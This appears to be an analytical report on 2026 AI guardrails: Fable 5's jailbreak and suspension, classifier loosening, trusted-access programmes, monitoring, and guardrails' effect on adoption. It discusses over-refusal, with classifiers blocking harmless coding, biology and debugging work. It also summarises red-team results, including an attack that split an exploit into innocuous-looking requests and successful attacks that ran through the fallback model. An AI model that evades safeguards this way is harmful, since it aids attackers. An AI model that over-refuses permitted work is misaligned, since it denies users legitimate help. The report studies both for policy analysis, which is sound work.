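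Anthropic's account gives the trigger for the order but not the government's reasoning, and an official could reasonably have been more worried than Anthropic. The company had said that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, and somebody had bypassed them almost at once. Even if this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, an official could not tell from it whether a later one would be worse, and might have wanted to stop access until experts had examined it.

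However, the order was poorly suited to that worry. Even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the ban on foreign nationals as written, it would not have kept an American criminal from using the same technique. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2.

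The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the testers meant the old safeguards too, the order is hard to explain as a technical judgement, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion.

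The stricter classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own reasoning, it prevented very little harm, since many other models could do what it blocked. Anthropic seems to have had to accept the extra blocks to get the model back on sale. Defenders of the government's caution could reply that the new classifier may also stop related techniques that nobody has found yet.

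Some users thought the model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* relays the results of another test, in which the overall score was about 10 points lower than in June. The largest drop was in observability, which means using a program's logs and measurements to work out what it is doing. That result is third-hand, but it would be consistent with a classifier wrongly flagging debugging as hacking.

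### Looser guardrails from August to November

Anthropic loosened the biology guardrails on 7 August. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on it, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could then help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons much more often, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

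The update did little for research biologists. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it still barred virology and toxicology. Those requests, along with requests for molecular design, went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with such work can look just like a request for help with a poison.

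Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. One reason was that Anthropic now allowed the model to look for security holes in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Anthropic still blocked searches for holes in compiled programs, the form that computers run.

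| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after 7 August | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a lab result | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Help with virology research | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Find holes in source code | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Find holes in a compiled program | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write an exploit | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

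Anthropic treats source code differently because defenders usually have it, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This reason is weaker for open-source software, since attackers can read that code too, but Anthropic's test results provide a second one. Mythos 5.1 found flaws in open-source projects in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which was already public, did so in 79.4%. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, however, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. The new model therefore improved mostly at writing exploits, which Fable 5.1 still blocks.

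Anthropic has described each of the two headline percentages in two ways. In August, it applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It described the 60% both as a drop in false alarms and as a drop in interventions of any kind. The drop in interventions was relative to Fable 5's "previous safeguards". If those were the stricter safeguards of July, some of the drop only undid July's tightening. However, Anthropic also expects significantly fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, though still more than with Opus 5.

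Anthropic published scores for both forms of the new model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on programming tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is 5.1 points, which paddo attributes to cybersecurity safeguards lowering Fable's score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That gap equals about one in 12 of the tasks that Mythos solved. The classifiers probably intervened more often than that, because Opus 4.8 took over the tasks they flagged and may have solved some of them.

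Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, said his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, again alongside a Mythos version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. This small difference is not comparable with the 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is a different test. For hacking and protein design, where the guardrails are strictest, the page gives only Mythos's scores, so it does not show how much Fable's users lose there.

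The model had also become more capable in biology, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep its limits on research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from a trial in which specialists used Mythos 5.2 for difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the specialists' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next level of biological risk, and Mowshowitz agreed.

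### Whether blocking biology brought the release forward

Anthropic says that blocking nearly all biology let people in other fields have Fable 5 "weeks or months" sooner than if it had held the model back until the safeguards were much better. This is plausible, since the better biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. The model was off the market for 19 of those days, so people outside biology gained about 40 days of use.

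Nobody can check how long the work would have taken without a launch. Anthropic might have finished sooner because customers would have been waiting for the model. It might also have taken longer without stored traffic from the released model, which it uses to find and reduce false alarms.

How much biologists lost depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it would have released nothing, they lost very little, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, and everyone else gained. If it would have released Fable 5 with the narrow weapons classifiers of its earlier models, lawyers and programmers would have had the model just as soon, and biologists could have used it for most of their work. Anthropic compares its decision only with the first alternative, a delay.

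Anthropic argues against the narrow classifiers on the grounds that, according to its own capability assessments, Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Readers who trust those assessments have good reason to prefer the broad block, though others may think it restricted biologists because of an exaggerated danger.

People who want stronger safeguards first might have preferred the delay. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch, and Anthropic released the model anyway, relying on several layers of protection and its ability to detect attacks. For people who would have preferred to wait, the 40 extra days of use for most customers also gave attackers more time to look for a way past the guardrails.

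### What happened to misses

A developer could eliminate fallbacks by switching off its classifiers, so a drop in fallbacks does not show how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. In its announcement of the August update, Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say how often.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers achieved the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful requests. This is a good result, but a perfect score cannot show whether the classifiers have become slightly weaker or stronger. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5.

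Outside testers hired by Anthropic also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced an exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but does not report testing this. Gray Swan, another security company, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

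The fallback is a different kind of weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An attacker can use that model, Opus 4.8, directly, so these results are less serious than they seem. But they do mean that the guardrail limits an attacker to the abilities of an older model and does not always stop the attack.

The model's own refusals had also changed. Anthropic tested the model without the classifiers, on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Without product instructions, the new model refused none of the harmless requests, compared with 0.03% for Mythos 5, but gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 2.9% for Mythos 5. Many of the additional harmful answers were about illegal drugs. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, counting practical detail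 as harmful even when the model discourages drug use.

With Claude.ai's standard instructions, the rate of harmful answers was about 0.5% for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.59% for Fable 5 to 0.34% for Fable 5.1. A business that uses the API and writes its own instructions may not get the same result, and would depend more on the classifiers to catch harmful content that the model fails to refuse.

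## Wider access for verified users

Fable 5.1 blocks a request to write an exploit whether it comes from a bank's security team or from someone planning to rob the bank. A guardrail that also depended on who is asking could help the security team and still stop the robber. This is the idea behind trusted access, in which users prove who they are and what they do, and the developer loosens some guardrails for them.

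### What an outside check adds

A user's claim to work in security is weak evidence because anyone can type it, and some models refuse more often when a prompt includes it. A passport or an entry in a business register is better evidence because an attacker can't produce it just by typing.

Suppose 2% of the people who ask for a certain kind of exploit mean harm. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to claim permission, then 2% of those who claim it mean harm, and the developer has learned nothing. Now suppose everyone goes through an outside check that 90% of defenders pass and only 1% of attackers do. The share of attackers among those who pass is

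(0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02%.

Suppose again that the developer blocks any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The developer would have to block everyone without the check, but can answer users who pass it.

About 17% of the people who failed the check are attackers, a much higher share than in the group as a whole. A developer with a good check therefore has a reason to be stricter with people who fail it, including the one defender in ten who could not pass.

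*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biology, bases its design on anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks verify a customer's identity at the start and then watch for suspicious transactions. The proposal uses both steps because misuse can begin after the identity check, and monitoring alone cannot trace it to a person. It relies on research institutions to vouch for users, since they already vet their staff and review their staff's experiments.

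### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software through the Project Glasswing programme. About 40 were getting access in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Users apply to join the Cyber Verification Program. It used to offer a single level of access to some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

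| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations with teams that test defences by attacking them | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming security holes | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
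| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of professional standing | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a security hole. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

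All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic's biology guardrails stay in place, and approved users may still get false alarms. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients.

Every tier includes Mythos. An independent researcher with a passport can now apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic reserved for about 40 organisations in April, and should hear back in two days.

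### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI started with a wider group, announcing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective identity checks that it could increasingly automate.

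The programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing and includes models OpenAI trained for that purpose. Under its current rules, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion seems hard to assess objectively or automatically.

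Removing classifiers may do little if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several security holes into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard guardrails and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removed the classifiers around it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover.

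Daybreak Blue users get the same guardrails as the public on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI loosens Astra's guardrails only under Daybreak Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. In April, OpenAI's programme was much more open than Anthropic's. By late November, independent researchers could apply for looser guardrails on Anthropic's newest models but not on OpenAI's.

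Both companies require users to own the systems they test or have permission to test them. OpenAI also keeps some guardrails in place under Daybreak Red.

### Programmes for life scientists

Biologists have fewer options. In August, while Fable still blocked their professional work, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on a programme to give them access to Mythos-class models. The programme, called the Life Sciences Verification Program, had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's public notice, *Claude Mythos access*, invites organisations to sign up for news about whether they may be eligible. It lists neither what stays blocked nor the eligibility criteria, so a laboratory can't work out in advance whether it would qualify.

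OpenAI publishes more of its terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Access is open to organisations that can prove their identity and have a research purpose consistent with their own mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name a person responsible for those controls, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approval covers OpenAI's general models, but GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

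OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. The models may then give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but they still block anything associated with weapons.

### NTI's framework for biological tools

Many biological AI tools are not language models. They learn from data such as protein sequences, and academic groups often publish them for anyone to download. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes sorting these tools into four risk levels and letting more people use a tool through an API than download it.

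| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
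| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To identify a legitimate user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and checks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, it might check a government ID and look for publications. For a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

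The rules for APIs are looser because the host can monitor use and keep guardrails in place. An API also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves, so this more controlled form of release may reach more people.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on case studies, interviews and a workshop with experts. They did not test how many dangerous users the checks would stop. The scientists whose chikungunya proposal was blocked by Anthropic's classifier might well have passed an affiliation check. The framework also relies on developers to rate their own tools, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. Developers who want their tools to be widely used also have a reason to rate their risk low.

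### Monitoring without handing over the data

Monitoring depends on stored records, and since June Anthropic has required that conversations with Mythos-class models, including Fable, be kept for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, these records can reveal, for example, a jailbreak attempt in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. No employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers may read them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

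The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. Under this arrangement, the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules.

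Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* puts more weight on practical obstacles. It explains that a business that lets another supplier store its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents, may be read only by employees of the business who have the right clearance.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced alongside Fable 5.1, let customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search recent traffic for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alerts to the customer's staff to investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

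The arrangement should work well against someone who steals a hospital's login, because the hospital wants to catch the thief. It gives less protection if the customer itself misuses the model or has nobody free to read the alerts. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

Until the system is ready, Anthropic has given eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, accepting for them the blind spot that its June rule was meant to remove. The system was still not generally available when Anthropic updated the Cyber Verification Program in October. These customers may be low-risk, but the decision suggests that Anthropic was not willing to lose them over 30 days of records.

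### Who gets left out

Independent researchers are most disadvantaged at the upper tiers. An individual who finds security holes for a living can get Defense Access from Anthropic, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. The security requirements are also easier for a bank to meet than for a volunteer. From 15 December, for example, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method.

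Developers can reach some small organisations through their suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme in which approved security companies build OpenAI's models into what they sell. A small hospital could then benefit without applying for access itself. Anthropic allows something similar if it approves the service, though the clients may not prompt the model themselves.

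Cost is another barrier, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These subsidies do not help applicants who fail the identity check. In August, OpenAI told applicants that they could not retry or appeal a failed Daybreak verification, whereas Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

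Foreign users have had a harder time getting access. The technology site tbreak reported that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations at its launch in September. The October rules for the Cyber Verification Program accept passports and national identity cards, and do not list being based in the US as a condition. But a foreign company that tests its country's power grid would have to let the US government take part in reviewing its application for Specialized Access, which its own government might object to.

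Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated check, to assess what applicants submit. OpenAI prefers automation because it leaves less room for arbitrary decisions. An automated check is consistent, but it will reject every legitimate scientist whose university has no website. A human reviewer could make exceptions for such scientists, but could also reject them out of prejudice.

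Neither company appears to publish the share of applicants it approves, so outsiders cannot tell how often the checks turn away defenders.

### Stolen logins and dishonest users

In the earlier example, answering verified users was justified because only 1% of attackers passed the check. If more than about 4.4% passed, the chance that a verified user meant harm would rise above 0.1%, and the developer should go back to blocking everyone. Attackers can also avoid the check by stealing or buying a verified user's login.

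Account theft becomes more likely as a programme grows. If each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 4% with 40 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. (Each organisation in Project Glasswing probably has many accounts, so the project's risk is higher than 4%.) A programme with thousands of users should therefore expect thefts and limit what a thief can do.

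Several of the rules serve this purpose. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers, and Defense Access currently requires API keys (the codes that programs use to log in) to expire within seven days. If the stolen customer access that a ShinyHunters affiliate used for about three weeks depended on an API key, the affiliate would have needed a new one each week under this rule. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key.

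Verification can also fail. In August, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those it had emailed to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI did not disclose how many people lost access or whether any of them had misused it.

An honest applicant may also turn dishonest later, or have a dishonest colleague. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access, and both companies monitor use, but a skilled insider's misuse can look much like the work the developer approved.

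### Privacy and the power to refuse

Trusted access requires people to give up privacy in exchange for a more useful model. The risk is greater for security researchers, because their prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities that a thief or a government could exploit after obtaining the records. A large bank can keep its records in its own cloud account, but an independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan has to hand over a photo ID and leave the records with Anthropic.

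The programmes also give developers a lot of power over other people's work. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend biology access, without a refund, to protect its services or its business. A firm that depends on this access may hesitate to criticise the company that grants it.

Defenders of the programmes can reply that the developer has this power anyway. Without trusted access, it would probably block exploit development for everyone, which would leave security firms worse off. Competition helps too, since a firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. This reply is fairly convincing in cybersecurity, where both companies publish their rules. It is weaker in biology, where Anthropic has not published its criteria, so a rejected laboratory would have little basis for challenging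 the decision.

Someone who thinks the blocked abilities should be public will not accept the reply, because it assumes the block is justified. Even supporters of the block could ask for an independent appeal and for published approval rates by country and organisation size, neither of which would help an attacker much.

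## Whether guardrails slow adoption or make it possible

A security team that can't get verified has to accept the blocks, give up on the task or use another company's model. If many users leave, the guardrail reduces use of the model. But the same guardrail might attract organisations that would consider the model too risky without it.

### Friction and trust

The friction claim is that guardrails add cost and delay, which pushes people towards models that are weaker or have no guardrails. The standard example is Hugging Face, which hosts open models. It turned to a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, when leading US models refused to help with its defence. Its co-founder, Clement Delangue, wrote that all defenders "need more powerful models without restrictions", as Soni and Singh of Reuters reported in July 2026. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access.

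One argument is that people will not adopt AI widely without safeguards because they will not trust it. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September 2026 that a technical lead would matter little if people, institutions and governments did not trust AI enough to use it. Lehane called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption", but gave no data to support this.

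Both sides have a commercial interest. Hugging Face benefits when more people use open models. OpenAI sells closed models with guardrails, so it benefits if buyers choose its products for their safeguards and if the law makes its rivals pay for similar ones. But Lehane wants mandatory rules to cover only the few best-funded laboratories and to spare startups, so the proposal would not burden OpenAI's smallest competitors.

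Guardrails can both drive away users and attract new ones, because friction affects people who already use a model and trust affects people who have not started. Suppose 180 of 1,000 firms use AI, and stronger guardrails drive away a tenth of them. Use still widens if more than 18 of the other 820 firms, or about 2.2%, adopt AI because of the guardrails. If 900 of the 1,000 firms already used AI, losing a tenth would mean losing 90, and more than 90 of the remaining 100 would have to adopt it. Guardrails are therefore more likely to widen use in sectors where few firms have adopted AI, provided the others have some use for it.

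### How to test the claims

A developer could test whether guardrails slow adoption by loosening them for a random half of its business customers. Six months later, it could compare how much each half used the model and, if customers shared their spending records, how much each half spent on rival models. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology guardrails in August 2026 offers a rougher test. If false alarms had been driving people away, use by clinics and schools should have risen more afterward than use by law firms, which the change barely affected.

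The trust claim is harder to test. One company's accident or good record could change how much customers trust every AI company, so an experiment on a single developer's customers would miss much of the effect. A better test would compare similar countries or sectors before and after only one of them introduced a safety rule.

Lehane's claim holds only if buyers know about the safeguards, trust the product more because of them, and use it more as a result. A correlation between trust and use would not show this, because people may come to trust AI by using it without trouble, and their trust may have nothing to do with guardrails. No public study appears to isolate the effect of either safeguards or regulation on how many organisations use AI.

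### The reasons businesses give

Official surveys at least record the reasons businesses give for not using AI. In a US Census Bureau survey, about 18% of firms used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). About 117,000 firms responded, roughly 10% of those asked. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten workers and 73% of those with at least 250 used AI in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*. The US survey includes firms with fewer than ten workers, so the two national figures are not comparable.

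*Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports the reasons firms in the state gave the Census survey for not using AI. The state's results closely track the national ones. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports 2025 results for Europe from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Firms in both surveys could give several reasons.

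| Reason | EU firms that considered AI but did not use it | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not useful or not applicable | 17.79% | About 63% |
| Lack of expertise or knowledge | 70.31% | About 22% |
| Concerns about privacy, data protection or security | 52.72% | About 22% |

The columns differ so much mainly because the European one leaves out firms that never considered AI. Only about 7% of firms in North Carolina named cost as a reason, while 53.61% of the firms in the European column named unclear legal consequences.

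Easing privacy worries could raise adoption, as the trust claim holds, but not by much. BCCI notes that only 11.1% of EU firms with at least ten workers are in the group that considered AI, so those with data protection concerns are about 6% of all such firms. Euronews (2026), using another analysis of Eurostat's data, puts the share at 7.95%. Even if better safeguards ended every privacy concern, they would not win over all of these firms, because the European percentages imply that at least 44% of the firms worried about data protection also lacked expertise.

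Other surveys also find that skills shortages are the main barrier to AI adoption. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports an OECD finding that half of small and medium-sized firms call a skills shortage their main barrier. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study in which euro-area firms ranked skills shortages first, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

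The most common answer in North Carolina also changes the earlier example. If 63% of the 820 firms without AI have no use for it, only about 300 are left to persuade. Guardrails that drove away 18 users would then have to attract about 6% of those 300 to break even.

The privacy and legal answers do not clearly support either claim. A firm worried about data protection might sign up if its supplier offered strong guarantees, as the trust claim predicts. But monitoring, which is itself a guardrail, can cause the same worry. Some banks and law firms stayed away from Anthropic's best models because the company insisted on storing their data for 30 days. Firms that complain about unclear legal consequences may not want looser rules either, since a clear, strict rule could help them more than a vague one.

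These surveys also capture almost none of the friction that guardrails cause. A firm that has never used a model has probably never had a request refused, so it will not cite refusals as a reason for not using one. Firms that do use a model count as users whether or not they lose hours to false alarms.

Trust may affect what firms let AI do more than whether they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. It also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some workers apparently start using AI before their employer does, which suggests that individuals need less reassurance than an organisation that could be liable for mistakes.

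### Medicine, finance and public administration

If safety rules affect adoption, sectors with different rules should adopt AI differently. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to tell from testing how a complex model will fail in use.

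Their medical example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, it could therefore "predict" sepsis partly from the treatment for it, a clue that was missing when doctors needed a warning.

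Narayanan and Kapoor describe the safety limits on such uses as extremely strong. Regulators often enforce these limits, for instance through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concerns about these rules becoming too burdensome are credible.

Supporters of either claim can use this account. If the rules cause the delay, loosening them would speed up adoption, as the friction claim predicts. But if the delay comes from the unreliability that the rules are meant to catch, hospitals would hesitate even without a regulator, and better testing would speed up adoption by giving them a reason to buy. If a regulator relaxed its rules, a lasting rise in use would support the friction claim, while a rise followed by a fall after a few bad failures would support the trust claim.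 Epic's tool fits the second pattern somewhat better, since it reached hospitals and then gave doctors good reason to be wary of the next such tool.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about reliability, and guardrails mostly limit what a model will do. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents does not make a sepsis tool more accurate. Hospitals may well need evidence of safety before they adopt AI, but they may not care much about the safeguards in Lehane's essay, which concentrates on dangerous capabilities and on models that act against their developers' intentions. Refusals are also unlikely to be the main obstacle in medicine, because most models rarely refuse medical questions.

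Finance has strict rules and high adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that between 50% and 60% of very large US firms in finance, professional services and information (the sector that includes software and publishing) used AI. Banks face much closer supervision than most software companies, so strict rules evidently don't prevent wide use. They may still affect which jobs a bank gives to AI. A bank that uses a language model to draft advertisements but an old statistical formula to decide on loans would still count as a user in the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor list insurance risk prediction among the uses where older methods dominate.

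Finance also added a guardrail after a failure. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Automated trading remained widespread, but it is much harder to establish whether circuit breakers made traders and investors more willing to rely on it. Circuit breakers cause little friction because they don't interrupt ordinary trades, whereas a safety classifier screens every request.

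The Census survey does not cover government agencies, so it has no comparable figure for public administration. But courts and child protection agencies are the main users of predictions about defendants and parents, and Narayanan and Kapoor found old methods still in use there. In these settings, buyers and the public may disagree about whether to trust a tool. Unlike a customer, a defendant can't choose different software, so an agency could adopt a tool that the people it judges distrust. It could also abandon a good one after a public outcry.

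### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic would accept. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

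Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

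Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which Reuters called a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon.

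Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands until the court reverses this ruling too.

A developer can therefore lose most of a sector because of a guardrail, but the friction in this case was unusual. The department objected to a supplier keeping any limits beyond the law. It did not leave because false alarms were wasting its staff's time, and the rulings do not depend on how often Claude refused a military request. If the California judge is right about retaliation, part of Anthropic's loss was punishment, and the loss would overstate how much business the same limits would drive away among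 ordinary customers.

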